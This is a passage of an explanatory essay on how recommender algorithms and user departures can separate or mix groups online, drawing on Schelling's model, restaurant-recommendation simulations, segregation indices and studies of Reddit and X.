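Recommending what similar people chose reduced segregation, unlike in the example with six users. Weng and colleagues found that the two least segregating algorithms concentrated people at the same restaurants. People's simulated visits were 4.4 to 6.2 times as similar to one another as their real visits, and many other restaurants lost all their simulated visitors. The algorithm that increased segregation used no data from other people and kept sending everyone back to familiar places. Retraining every week strengthened both tendencies. The simulated residents never reacted to who else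 was there, so Schelling's mechanism played no part in either result.

A system can therefore separate people by a trait it has no data on, or mix them, depending on whether it mostly recommends what is popular within a cluster of users or what is popular with everyone.

A cascade among users is also less likely when they can't see the trait that divides them. In Schelling's model, people can leave because of the mix only if they can recognise who belongs to which group. Members of an online group who can't tell how old the others are can't react to their ages, although they may react to something related to age, such as what people talk about.

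### One model for everyone

People on the checkerboard know only the squares around them. A platform's operator has data on all its users and could find arrangements that people moving one at a time would miss, such as the alternating line that would have satisfied all 70 of Schelling's stars and zeros. The operator could also coordinate users' moves. In Schelling's model with fixed boundaries, an all-white area can stay that way because no one person can get enough black people to move in together. Software might bring enough people into an online group together by suggesting it to many of them at once.

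Software with data on everyone can in principle prevent a Schelling effect, but in practice having that data may change little. As Weng and colleagues point out, researchers have mostly judged recommendations one at a time, by how well an item suits the person who gets it. A program built to do well on that measure uses its data on everyone to make better predictions for each person, without accounting for how its recommendations affect the mix of people.

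When one model serves everyone, its mistakes can also all favor the same group. If 100 people from two equally large groups find an online community through separate decisions, the split will be 60:40 or more uneven only about 6% of the time. But if a single model recommends the community and slightly overestimates how much one group will like it, so that each newcomer has a 60% chance of belonging to that group, a 60:40 split is the average result. In Törnberg's model of communities, that imbalance is enough to start a cascade when users leave if at most one in ten of the people they meet is similar to them. Shared errors therefore strengthen the Schelling effect by making the uneven starts it depends on much more common.

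Researchers have studied a related problem called "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the main result, which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published in 2021. Organisations can all end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is better than what each would otherwise use, because they all make the same errors. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of banks that assess borrowers in the same way, so a person rejected by one is rejected by all. It adds that algorithms can produce such uniform outcomes even if they share only some components.

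The consequences are disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that some people will be shut out everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found that, in two-sided matching markets, a shared algorithm can help applicants find viable matches but makes outcomes more variable for high-risk applicants. Whether shared errors separate people depends on whether the errors differ between groups, since an error that affects everyone equally may be harmful without separating anybody.

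A shared model can also draw people together. *To Recommend or Not?* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) compares a person who searches for a film alone with a recommender that chooses one for her. She knows her taste but has to guess from trailers and reviews what the films are like, while the recommender has full information about the films but only an estimate of her taste. Both can reduce their average error by "shrinkage", which means moving an uncertain estimate towards the average.

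Shrinkage has opposite effects in the two cases. Suppose there are countless films, tastes and films each vary with a variance of 1, and the guesses have an error variance of 1 too. The model then gives these variances for the films that people end up with:

| Who chooses | Guesses taken at face value | Guesses moved towards the average |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| The recommender | 2 | 0.5 |

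A person who distrusts trailers assumes that a film is only half as unusual as it looks, so she picks one that looks twice as unusual as her taste. A recommender that allows for errors in its data instead treats her taste as only half as unusual as it appears, and picks something closer to the middle. Chang and Ugander found the same pattern in simulations based on real film ratings.

Shrinkage moves a recommender's guesses towards an average, and its effect depends on which average the system uses. Using the average of all users brings the recommendations of different groups closer together, while using the average of each user's cluster makes recommendations within a cluster more alike and keeps the clusters apart.

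### Places, moves and changing tastes

Internet users can belong to many communities at once, so it matters less if any one of them tips. In the example above, A still meets D in the cooking group, however separate their other groups are. Törnberg mentions overlapping memberships among the features of real platforms that may slow or counteract separation. But belonging to many groups also makes it easy to leave one, so people may leave over smaller annoyances. And the overlap only preserves contact if the groups divide people along different lines, whereas six of the seven groups in the example divide them by age.

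Scarcity can also work against separation. Schelling considered an area that 100 white and 50 black people might live in, where the most tolerant people accept five of the other group for each of their own. White residents keep arriving until the black residents leave, because no number of black residents will accept more than 62 white ones. But if the area admits at most 40 white residents, it can settle at about 40 of each. Online groups rarely have a limit of this kind, so the majority can keep growing. On the other hand, newcomers don't take anyone's place, so minority members who want to stay can do so. Capacity didn't seem crucial for the restaurants in Boston, where Weng and colleagues found that the algorithms ranked in the same order by segregation at every limit they tried, including no limit.

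Moving house is costly and happens all at once. On the checkerboard, a small imbalance has no effect until somebody falls below their threshold, so mixtures survive when thresholds are low. A ranking has no threshold and can change after every click. In the example, if A joins the skateboarding group, A and B share three groups instead of two. The anime group's score for B then rises from 4 to 5, while the scores of the older users' groups stay at 2. This makes B's ranking slightly more one-sided, even if A and B have never spoken.

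This makes separation easier to start but also easier to reverse, since nobody has to move house to change a ranking back. A's choice hasn't started a cascade yet. The program was already going to suggest anime to B, so the choice has changed a score without changing what B does. A cascade requires changes large enough to alter other users' choices, which then alter the rankings of more users.

The last assumption is that people keep the preferences they started with. Preference amplification, in which people come to like what a system shows them, would make separation by taste stronger over time. But exposure could also weaken separation, depending on what the system shows. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026) describes an online experiment with American residents in which simple changes to the social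 media ("SoMe") algorithm affected what people came to believe. As the title indicates, alternative algorithms could make beliefs less polarised.

### When users react to the software

Sorting by taste can separate people without a cascade, but it can also start one. Suppose the program begins to suggest the cooking group mainly to older people because its most active members are older. The younger members may find that the conversation has changed and leave. The program is then even less likely to suggest the group to young people, and more of the remaining ones leave. Here the recommender creates the first imbalance, as income differences do in Schelling's account, and users increase it by leaving.

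A cascade is possible even if users don't care about one another, because a service's prediction errors can cause it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies a service that retrains on its current users and tries to minimise their average error. Users who get poor predictions are more likely to leave. For example, if speech recognition works badly for people with a certain accent, some of them give up on it, and the next version learns from fewer recordings of that accent.

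In their simplest case, one group needs the prediction −1 and the other +1, but the service makes a single prediction for everyone. The prediction that minimises the average squared error is the average of what its users need. With equal groups this is 0, and everyone has an error of 1. If one group becomes larger, the prediction moves towards it. For a user whose group makes up a share *s* of all users, the squared error is

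4(1 − *s*)².

Hashimoto and colleagues let users stay for another round with probability *e*^(−error), which gives the following:

| Share of users in one's own group | Chance of staying for another round |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% |
| 80% | 85% |

These users know nothing about one another and want only accurate predictions. But they behave as if they preferred their own group, because accuracy depends on who else uses the service. The software has given them something like the gradual preferences in later versions of Schelling's model. They also meet the condition in Zhang's theorem that people must be better off with only their own group than with only the other group.

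An equal split can't last under these conditions. If equal numbers of new users from both groups arrive each round, one group's small lead grows by about 10% per round. Eventually the service predicts almost perfectly for that group, while about 98% of the other group's users leave after each round. In another simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, a service was at first similarly accurate for two groups of 1,000 users. After 500 rounds, small random differences in accuracy alone had left it with almost no data from one of them. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that minimising average error can worsen the imbalance between groups over time, even if each decision follows a rule that seems fair.

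If there is only one service, the underserved group just leaves, but if there are several, the groups can sort themselves between them. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) analysed users who gradually shift to whichever service predicts better for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. They proved that an outcome can be stable only if each group either uses a single service or is spread over several that are all ideal for it. A spread like this is fragile, since a tiny change in what the group needs can destroy it. In a simulation with California census data, three services predicted how long people's commutes took. Six racial groups started out spread almost evenly over the services, and each ended up using only one.

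This is close to a Schelling effect, because each departure makes further departures more likely and the groups separate without wanting to. But the outcome may be good for them. If the −1 and +1 groups split between two services, each service can predict perfectly for its users, and everyone's error falls from 1 to 0. Dean and colleagues proved that the average error across all users never rises as people and services adjust, although the error for some groups can. Users who want only accurate predictions lose nothing they wanted when the other group leaves, whereas people in Schelling's model who like mixed company can all end up without it.

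Both results depend on users leaving when predictions are poor, and on a conflict between the groups' needs. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the equal split becomes unstable when improving predictions for one group worsens them enough for the other, and how much is enough depends on how readily users leave. A recommender that learns each person's taste separately can avoid much of this conflict, because it can predict −1 for one user and +1 for another. Personalisation would then prevent the cascade by keeping both groups on the platform, even while showing them different things. It works least well for new users, because the system has little information about them beyond what it has learned from everyone else.

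## Measuring separation and choosing a comparison

If a service keeps two groups of users by showing them different things, its membership records will look mixed even though its feeds are separated. High separation in either the membership or the feeds wouldn't show whether the software caused it, because the users may have been just as separated before they joined. To tell whether a system amplifies separation or only reflects it, researchers need a measure that accounts for chance and a comparison with what the same people would do under some alternative.

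### Three measures

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns* sorts about twenty measures of residential segregation into five dimensions. Three of the dimensions concern physical space, such as how close a group lives to the city centre. The other two, evenness and exposure, carry over easily to platforms. Evenness concerns whether two groups are distributed across places in the same way, and exposure concerns how likely their members are to meet.

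The usual measure of evenness is the dissimilarity index. Suppose community *j* has *x*ⱼ of the *X* blue users on a platform and *y*ⱼ of the *Y* green ones. Then

*D* = ½ × the sum over all communities of |*x*ⱼ/*X* − *y*ⱼ/*Y*|.

The index is 0 when every community has the same mix and 1 when no community contains both groups. It also equals the share of blue users who would have to switch communities to give every community the same mix.

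The isolation index measures exposure. If community *j* has *t*ⱼ members in total, the isolation of blue users is

*I* = the sum over all communities of (*x*ⱼ/*X*) × (*x*ⱼ/*t*ⱼ),

which is the share of blue users in the community of the average blue user. Here are both indices for two platforms, each with 100 users in two communities:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 40 blue, 10 green | 9 blue, 18 green |
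| Community 2 | 10 blue, 40 green | 1 blue, 72 green |
| Dissimilarity | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Isolation of blue users | 0.68 | 0.30 |

On platform A, community 1 has 80% of the blue users and 20% of the green ones, a difference of 0.6. Community 2 has the reverse, so the differences total 1.2, and half of that is 0.6. Isolation, *I*, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because 80% of blue users are in a community that is 80% blue and the rest are in one that is 20% blue.

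Platform B is more separated by dissimilarity, but A is more separated by isolation. Seven of the ten blue users on B would have to switch communities to even out the mix, compared with 30 of the 50 on A. But B has so few blue users that even in community 1, where nearly all of them are, two-thirds of the members are green. The Census Bureau explains that measures of exposure, such as isolation, depend on the relative size of the groups, unlike measures of evenness, such as dissimilarity. Isolation is closer to what matters in Schelling's model, because thresholds refer to the share of similar people around a person. Dissimilarity is more useful for comparing how two systems distribute their users when the groups differ in size.

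A network of follows or friendships may have no communities to count, so researchers count ties instead. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines the assortativity coefficient as

*r* = (*w* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

where *w* is the share of ties within groups and *c* is the share expected by chance. If *a*₁ is the share of ties that start in group 1 and *b*₁ the share that end there, then *c* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … . According to *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017), this is what random rewiring would produce if each group kept its total number of tie ends. In Newman's example, a 1992 survey of heterosexual partners in San Francisco, 74% of partnerships were within one of four racial categories. Chance would have given 31%, so *r* was 0.62.

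### Allowing for chance

Under random mixing, blue users' isolation would be about 0.50 on platform A but about 0.10 on platform B, where they make up only 10% of users. *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) allows for this by using (*I* − *P*)/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the group's share of the total. This adjusted index is 0.36 for A and 0.22 for B, so the disagreement with dissimilarity remains. The index also equals the blue share of the average blue user's community minus the blue share of the average green user's community. On A, these shares are 68% and 32%.

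Gentzkow and Shapiro also avoid counting people as exposed to themselves. This matters in small communities. In a forum of ten people drawn at random from two equally large groups, counting oneself raises the expected share of similar members from 50% to 55%.

The dissimilarity index (*D*) needs a different correction because it measures distance from an even distribution, which chance rarely produces. Carrington and Troske (1997), in *On Measuring Segregation in Samples with Small Units*, showed that random allocation alone makes small units very uneven. Suppose firms with two employees each hire at random from a population that is half male and half female. A quarter of the firms will have only men and a quarter only women, so *D* will be 0.5. Allen, Burgess and colleagues (2014), in *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation*, calculate that if 20 people, two of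 them from a minority, are randomly assigned to four units, the expected *D* is 0.56.

In Törnberg's model, which has 20 communities of about 100 members, the random start gives a *D* of only about 0.08. But a platform made up of small group chats would look strongly separated under any rule, or even with no rule at all. A simple remedy is to randomly reassign the users among the existing groups many times, keeping each group's size fixed, compute *D* each time, and report how far the real value exceeds the average of the random ones.

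Assortativity accounts for the mixing expected from random ties, but the E–I index, which Larooij and Törnberg used for their simulated platform, does not. With two equal groups, random ties give an E–I index of 0, but if one group has 90% of the tie ends, 82% of random ties fall within groups and the index is −0.64.

Assortativity can still understate separation when one group is small, as Karimi and Oliveira (2022) argue in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*. Women made up 6% of a collaboration network on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 90% of all ties were between people of the same gender, almost exactly the share expected by chance, so *r* was only 0.04. But about 9% of women's ties were with other women, compared with the 5% expected by chance. (These shares assume that two column headings in the paper's table are swapped,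 because the counts give the reported *r* only if they are.) Adjusting for group size raised the coefficient to about 0.15.

An increase in a minority's share can also look like growing separation. In a network of computer scientists, *r* rose to 0.10 between 1980 and 2010 as women's share went from 11% to 21%, while the adjusted coefficient stayed around 0.15. But *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) proves that dividing by group size makes the coefficient lose other desirable properties. Both versions can also be zero when a minority strongly prefers its own members and the majority prefers outsiders. It is safer to report how many of each group's ties are internal and how many would be internal by chance.

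### Membership and exposure

Structural and perceived separation can differ widely. With a strong filter like the one in Törnberg's simulations, people in evenly mixed communities can still mostly come across others who agree with them.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found the opposite pattern among American news sites in 2009, where some sites had one-sided audiences but their visitors' reading was not one-sided. More than 98% of the visitors to the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh's site who gave a political leaning were conservative. Yet the site's visitors were more likely than typical online news readers to have also visited the *New York Times* site. Across all sites, the average conservative's exposure to conservatives was 60.6% and the average liberal's was 53.1%, which gives an adjusted isolation index of 7.5 percentage points. The index was 18.7 points for people's neighbours and 30.3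 points for the people they trusted.

These data record which sites people opened, and two people on the same site may read different stories. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore looked at two days when one event dominated the news, the Virginia Tech shootings in 2007 and the presidential election in 2008. Isolation was, if anything, lower than usual. But on a site with a personalised feed, two people who open the same page can see entirely different posts, so counting visits would miss separation in what they see. A single figure combining membership with exposure would also not show which of the two a change to the ranking had affected.

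### What to compare with

Offline life might seem a natural comparison. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) matched American voters to the accounts they followed on Twitter and found that supporters of both parties were more isolated in their neighbourhoods than online. That is evidence against the idea that the internet separates people more than geography does. But it can't show what the software contributed, because people choose homes and accounts for different reasons. Other comparisons change one thing at a time:

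| Alternative | What the difference shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | The effect of having a recommender at all | Past behaviour may reflect earlier recommendations |
| Chronological order | The effect of ranking posts from the same accounts | Recommendations may have influenced whom people follow |
| Random choice from the same options | The effect of the ranking rule, apart from what is within reach | Few people would keep using such a service |
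| The same algorithm, trained once | The effect of the retraining loop | Leaves out what the first version already does |
| The same system, with users who ignore one another | The effect of users' reactions to who else is there | Usually requires a simulation |

Experiments on real platforms have mostly changed the ranking, because a company can change it for some users and not others. Only the last comparison isolates Schelling's mechanism.

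*SocioVerse2* (2026) separates the effect of moving from the effect of reacting. It simulates Chicago, using a language model to make households' decisions. The simulation starts from the 2010 census with 15% of households moved at random, which lowers the dissimilarity between black and white residents from 0.835 to about 0.72. After 15 steps, dissimilarity has risen to 0.782. For comparison, the study runs five simpler rules on the same map with the same limit on moves per step. These include random reassignment, which shows what movement alone does, and two versions of Schelling's rule with a threshold of one-half.

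Simulating choices without an algorithm requires an assumption about how people would choose unaided. For this, *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) used a standard model of human movement, in which people either return to places they know or explore new ones nearby. The data were check-ins from New York and Tokyo, including 166,306 by 1,083 people in New York. In the simulation, the share of choices that followed a recommender ranged from none to all, and the recommender retrained every week.

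Mauro and colleagues measured how unevenly visits were spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all places get equally many visits and approaches 1 if a single place gets them all. With each of their main algorithms, individuals spread their visits more evenly over the places they went to, but with several of these algorithms, visits across the whole city became more concentrated. When everyone followed the recommendations of a neural model called MultiVAE, the citywide coefficient rose by about 47%. People visited a greater variety of places, but these were more often the same popular ones.

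More people therefore crossed paths, but the study has no income groups, so it doesn't show whether rich and poor did. A person can visit a greater variety of places and still meet only people like themselves, although such variety is often treated as a sign that a recommender isn't isolating anyone.

### Restaurant recommendations in four cities

Weng and colleagues' simulation adds income groups and makes several of these comparisons at once. It uses GPS data from October 2016 to March 2017 for Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They simulated 8,000 residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas, with equal numbers from four income groups. These residents had visited between 8,946 and 21,852 restaurants and other food venues per area in the first four months. They also kept the real visits of between 65,525 and 290,977 other people per area, so the simulated residents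 shared restaurants with a realistic crowd.

The simulation works as follows:

1. Residents keep the dates and durations of all their recorded trips. Only the choice of restaurant changes.
2. For each food trip, the program draws a search radius from the distances residents had travelled to unfamiliar places. The algorithm ranks the restaurants within that radius that still have room.
3. The resident picks one of the top 20, with higher scores more likely.
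4. At the end of each week, the algorithm retrains on the previous four months of visits, including those it suggested.

The six-month schedules repeat for about three years, and the results are averages over the last six months. To measure separation, Weng and colleagues first work out the income mix at each restaurant, weighted by how long people stay. They average this over the restaurants a person visits, weighted by that person's time. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the resulting shares for the four income groups, the person's segregation is

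*S* = ⅔ × (|*p*₁ − ¼| + |*p*₂ − ¼| + |*p*₃ − ¼| + |*p*₄ − ¼|).

Someone who eats only at a restaurant where the groups account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of visitors' time scores 0.27, close to the Boston average. Someone who divides their time equally between that restaurant and one with those shares reversed scores 0, although neither restaurant is evenly mixed. *S* therefore measures a person's combined exposure across all the places they visit, and a city could score low even if its individual restaurants were quite separated.

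Chance also affects *S*. The study includes people with as few as five visits in three months, to restaurants with as few as 20 visitors. Someone with five visits, each to a different restaurant with 20 visitors, would score about 0.09 even if visitors arrived at random. Most residents probably made more visits, and to busier places, which would make this effect smaller. Shuffling the income labels would show how much of the score is due to chance.

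These are the averages in each area:

| | Boston | San Francisco | Detroit | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed visits | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.276 | 0.299 |
| Own past visits, trained once | 0.307 | 0.336 | 0.288 | 0.308 |
| Own past visits, retrained weekly | 0.353 | 0.382 | 0.323 | 0.343 |
| Restaurants with the same visitors | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.277 | 0.295 |
| Visits by similar people | 0.225 | 0.279 | 0.226 | 0.252 |
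| Where everyone tends to go next | 0.182 | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.214 |

The algorithm that ranks restaurants by a person's own past visits was the most accurate in every area. It raised segregation by 15–21%, and 74–79% of that increase came from retraining. In Boston, for example, the first version of the algorithm raised segregation from 0.291 to 0.307, and retraining raised it by another 0.046. Retraining probably has this effect because the algorithm uses only the last four months of visits. A restaurant that a resident happens not to visit for that long drops out of their history, so their choices narrow. A test of the first version alone would have found an increase of only 3–6%.

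The two algorithms in the bottom rows reduced segregation, mostly from the start. Retraining accounts for only 25–41% of their effect.

Choosing at random among the restaurants within reach gave the lowest segregation figure in Boston (0.163), so people's locations don't force them to be as separated as they are. Whether an algorithm appears to reduce or increase segregation can also depend on the comparison. The algorithm that recommends restaurants with the same visitors left Bostonians 3% less segregated than their observed visits did, but 74% more segregated than random choice did.

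The lowest income group was the most segregated under every algorithm. Weng and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate algorithm increased this group's segregation, raising its score in Boston from 0.360 to 0.413. But the algorithm raised the highest income group's score by more, from 0.256 to 0.322, as it did in the other three areas.

Accuracy here means how near the top of its list an algorithm placed the restaurants that people visited in the last two months of the data. The more accurate algorithms segregated people more in every area, because people tend to return to familiar places, and an algorithm that predicts this well also encourages it. But four algorithms are too few to establish a general rule. A neural model that Weng and colleagues tried in Boston was a third less accurate than the algorithm based on similar people, yet left residents equally segregated.

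### Promoting less popular restaurants

All four algorithms also left many restaurants without a single simulated visitor, from 21% to 71% of them depending on the area and algorithm. (Other people's visits continued, so this doesn't mean that the restaurants would close.) Weng and colleagues tested a remedy that a platform could add to its existing algorithm. It gives each restaurant the new score

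(1 − λ) × old score + λ × bonus,

where the bonus is larger for restaurants that fewer residents visited in the last four months, and λ sets its weight. In Boston, they chose the largest tested λ that lowered accuracy by no more than 15%:

| What the algorithm uses | Loss of accuracy | Change in unvisited restaurants | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own past visits | 11.3% | −58.3% | −7.0% |
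| Restaurants with the same visitors | 13.7% | −54.3% | −14.2% |
| Visits by similar people | 13.5% | −75.4% | −3.6% |
| Where everyone tends to go next | 14.5% | −73.4% | +1.1% |

The remedy works well for restaurants but less well for people. With the most accurate algorithm, it left residents 13% more segregated than in their observed visits, down from 21%. Each row comes from a single run, so the smallest changes could be noise. Weaker versions of the remedy did little to reduce segregation, except with the algorithm in the second row.

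A platform could reduce segregation further by changing its algorithm. In Boston, switching from recommendations based on people's own past visits to ones based on which restaurants share visitors would reduce accuracy by about 4%. It would bring segregation down to 0.283, compared with about 0.328 for the remedy, and leave 21% of restaurants unvisited instead of 19%. The remedy is still useful to a platform that can't replace its algorithm.

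Weng and colleagues also tested an adjustment that recommends less popular places to each person in proportion to how often that person had chosen them. It had little effect because most people had rarely chosen such places. This suggests that a remedy should promote them to everyone, including people whose past choices show no interest in them.

### How far the results reach

In the main simulation, residents followed a recommendation on every food trip. When Bostonians followed one on only a quarter, half or three-quarters of trips, the algorithms still ranked in the same order by segregation, but the differences from observed visits were presumably smaller. The order was also the same for parks and other recreation venues, where the most accurate algorithm raised segregation by about 11%.

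The data contain no personal incomes, so everyone in the same small census area is placed in the income group that matches the area's median. A person who eats near home with neighbours therefore counts as meeting people from their own income group, whatever the neighbours earn. This could exaggerate the segregation caused by an algorithm that sends people back to familiar places, if those places are close to home.

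All the algorithms except the neural model in Boston are simple, and some are decades old, so the figures of 15–21% are not estimates for any current app. People also already used review sites and maps in 2016, so their observed visits aren't quite what they would have chosen without any algorithm.

The residents don't react to who else is present, so the increase in segregation isn't a Schelling effect. Apart from the effect of restaurants filling up, it comes from thousands of separate feedback loops, each between one person and one recommender. This is closer to preference amplification, but of habits rather than tastes.

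A Schelling effect could arise if residents did react. Weng and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to avoid restaurants where their own income group is a small minority. If residents turned down such restaurants, each refusal would make the visitors more uniform and give the next person from the same group more reason to refuse, and the algorithm would learn from the result. Running the simulation with and without these refusals would show how much separation they cause.

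Refusals would probably affect some algorithms more than others. In Boston, under the most accurate algorithm, 20% of the places a resident visited were ones where their own income group accounted for at least half of the time spent by other visitors. Under the algorithm that mixed people most, the share was only 11%. The algorithms that look best in the simulation may therefore do so partly because its residents never refuse.

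## Testing the mechanism on social platforms

Weng and colleagues' simulated diners never turned down a restaurant because of who else was there. Users of social platforms can react to one another, so their behaviour offers a test of Schelling's mechanism outside a simulation. Some of the predictions hold up better than others:

| Prediction | Evidence from real platforms |
|---|---|
| People who fit a community badly are more likely to leave it | Holds on one forum, but the difference is small |
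| Separation grows because existing users move | Largely fails for Reddit in 2016, although the study could have missed tipping inside communities |
| Filtering keeps people from leaving | Holds for use of X as a whole, but the experiment didn't look at mixed communities |
| Outnumbered users leave a platform for another | Fails for Twitter, where the larger group withdrew |
| Users end up almost completely separated | Fails for the accounts that most people follow on Twitter |

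The studies behind these answers didn't survey users about what mix of people they would accept, so they can't directly establish a Schelling effect. They can show whether the steps that lead to one occur.

### Whether misfits leave

Törnberg used r/MensRights, a large Reddit forum, to test the community model's central assumption. People with varied views on gender wrote there in its early years, but it gradually became one of the main echo chambers of the "manosphere", a set of online communities often hostile to feminism.

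Törnberg collected the forum's comments up to 2015 and kept users who had written at least five comments and been active in at least two months. A language model turned each user's comments for a month into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The average of all users' numbers was the forum's centre for that month, and a user's distance from it indicated how badly they fitted in. Users counted as having left if they wrote nothing for the next six months.

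Users further from the centre were more likely to leave. Users left after 13.5% of observations in the closest quarter and 20.0% in the furthest. After adjusting for the year and the user's time on the forum, each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with about 17% higher odds of leaving, equivalent to a rise from a 16% chance to about 18%.

Törnberg describes this as an illustration rather than a test of the model, and gives four reasons for caution:

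- Some people may both write unusually and give up forums quickly, whatever the other members are like. The regression doesn't separate such lasting differences between people from dissatisfaction with the forum.
- Distance reflects unusual topics and styles as well as disagreement.
- People who stop posting may have lost interest in Reddit altogether.
- The same users appear many times, and all of them help to determine the centre, so the estimate may be less precise than it looks.

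How much people write could also explain part of the result. A single short comment will probably lie further from the centre than a month's worth of comments, whose peculiarities average out. People who rarely comment are presumably more likely to stop, and the regression doesn't control for the number of comments.

Even at face value, the effect is far weaker than in the model. In a modeled 60:40 community at θ = 0.1, minority members are 28 times as likely to leave as majority members. On r/MensRights, the furthest quarter of members left only about 1.5 times as often as the closest quarter. If everyone had left at the rate of the closest quarter, at least 73% of the departures would still have happened.

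As in Cao and Cortez's model, if newcomers come equally from both sides, a ratio of 1.5 keeps a 60:40 majority's lead constant rather than increasing it. The comparison is rough, because being far from the linguistic centre isn't the same as belonging to a minority. But it suggests that departures alone may not have made r/MensRights uniform, and that newcomers attracted by its views could account for much of the uniformity.

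Törnberg also chose a forum that was already known as an echo chamber. If misfits leave forums that stay mixed just as often, their departures can't explain why other forums become echo chambers. Törnberg also doesn't examine whether one person's departure made others more likely to leave, which a cascade requires.

There is similar evidence for follow links. Tokita and colleagues tracked the followers of four news outlets on Twitter and estimated how closely each outlet's coverage matched that of the Associated Press. On a scale where 1 means identical coverage, USA Today scored 0.92, CBS News 0.88, the Washington Examiner 0.61 and Vox 0.41. The lower an outlet's score, the more often its followers lost followers of the opposite ideology, an ordering that would occur by chance one time in 24. The effect was small, as expected given how rarely people unfollow anyone.

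### Whether existing users moved

In Schelling's checkerboard model and in Törnberg's, the population stays the same, so all the separation comes from people changing places. Reddit is a good site to look for such moves because people mostly found communities for themselves in its first years, when it personalised its recommendations very little.

Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, analysed 5.1 billion Reddit comments from 2005 to 2018. They treated two communities as similar if the same kinds of people commented in both, regardless of what those people wrote. They then scored about 10,000 communities from left to right by comparing their commenters with those of r/democrats and r/Conservative, and with those of nine similar pairs of communities. The scores closely matched the political leanings that some communities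 state in their descriptions.

Political discussion on Reddit was clearly separated by political leaning. The most left-wing communities accounted for 8% of it, but people who commented in them made an average of 44% of their political comments there. For the most right-wing communities, the figures were 16% and 62%.

Waller and Anderson measured polarisation by how far the average political comment was from the middle of the scale, in standard deviations. From 2012 to 2015, the figure stayed between 1.08 and 1.28. By November 2016, when Donald Trump won the presidential election, it had reached 1.86, and the share of political activity in far-left and far-right communities had risen to 24.8%, from 2.8% in January 2015.

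Few people who already discussed politics in moderate communities moved to more extreme ones, which suggests that relocation wasn't the main cause of the increase in polarisation. Before 2016, only 1.9% to 3.3% of users moved at least one standard deviation towards an extreme over 12 months, and the figure peaked at 11.3% in November 2016. People who first commented on politics in 2016 accounted for 38% of that year's political activity. If they had been only as polarised as the average user in 2015, the increase would have been less than half as large. Much of the separation therefore came from people who had never taken part in the more moderate political communities and so couldn't have left them.

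The timing doesn't suggest a chain reaction either. Users who had begun discussing politics in different years all became more polarised in the same months, which points to a common cause such as the election campaign. A chain reaction would presumably have reached different communities at different times. The change was also confined to the right, where the average distance from the middle rose from 2.12 to 3.55 in a year, while on the left it went from 1.60 to 1.57.

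This evidence has two limits. Waller and Anderson calculate that newcomers account for about 54% of the increase, which is more than their share of activity, but existing users account for the other 46%. More importantly, each community has a single score for all 14 years. If a mixed community lost its left-wing members, its score would stay the same, and the people who remained would appear not to have moved. Waller and Anderson expect such changes to be exceptional because most communities have a fixed topic. But Törnberg's model describes this kind of change, and r/MensRights kept its topic while its membership became more uniform. The study is strong evidence against users moving from moderate to extreme communities, but much weaker evidence against tipping within a community.

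In Schelling's model of a single area, the group that arrives faster can drive the other out. The newcomers to Reddit in 2016 could similarly have made existing members leave, but Waller and Anderson didn't examine this.

Newcomers also contribute to segregation offline. In *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, Brown, Cantoni and colleagues used data on 143 million voters and found that Democrats and Republicans increasingly live apart mainly because new voters entered the electorate and existing voters left the Democratic Party, rather than because people moved house.

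### Whether the algorithm adds to separation

Experiments during the 2020 US election seemed to show that ranking algorithms have little political effect. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. This changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarisation.

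Switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects, however, because people can keep following the accounts they found through it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off in the summer of 2023. They paid active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed. The study was completed by 4,965 people, and the researchers could see whom 2,387 of them followed.

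| | Chronological before, no change | Chronological before, switched to algorithm | Algorithm before, no change | Algorithm before, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Followed any political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts they followed. Switching it off had no significant effect. The accounts they added also changed what people would see in a chronological feed, which shows only accounts that the user follows. This feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not.

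This could explain why the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found so little effect, since their participants had already used the algorithm for years. But people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm than those who don't. Gauthier and colleagues could adjust for age, education and similar traits, but not for differences in personality.

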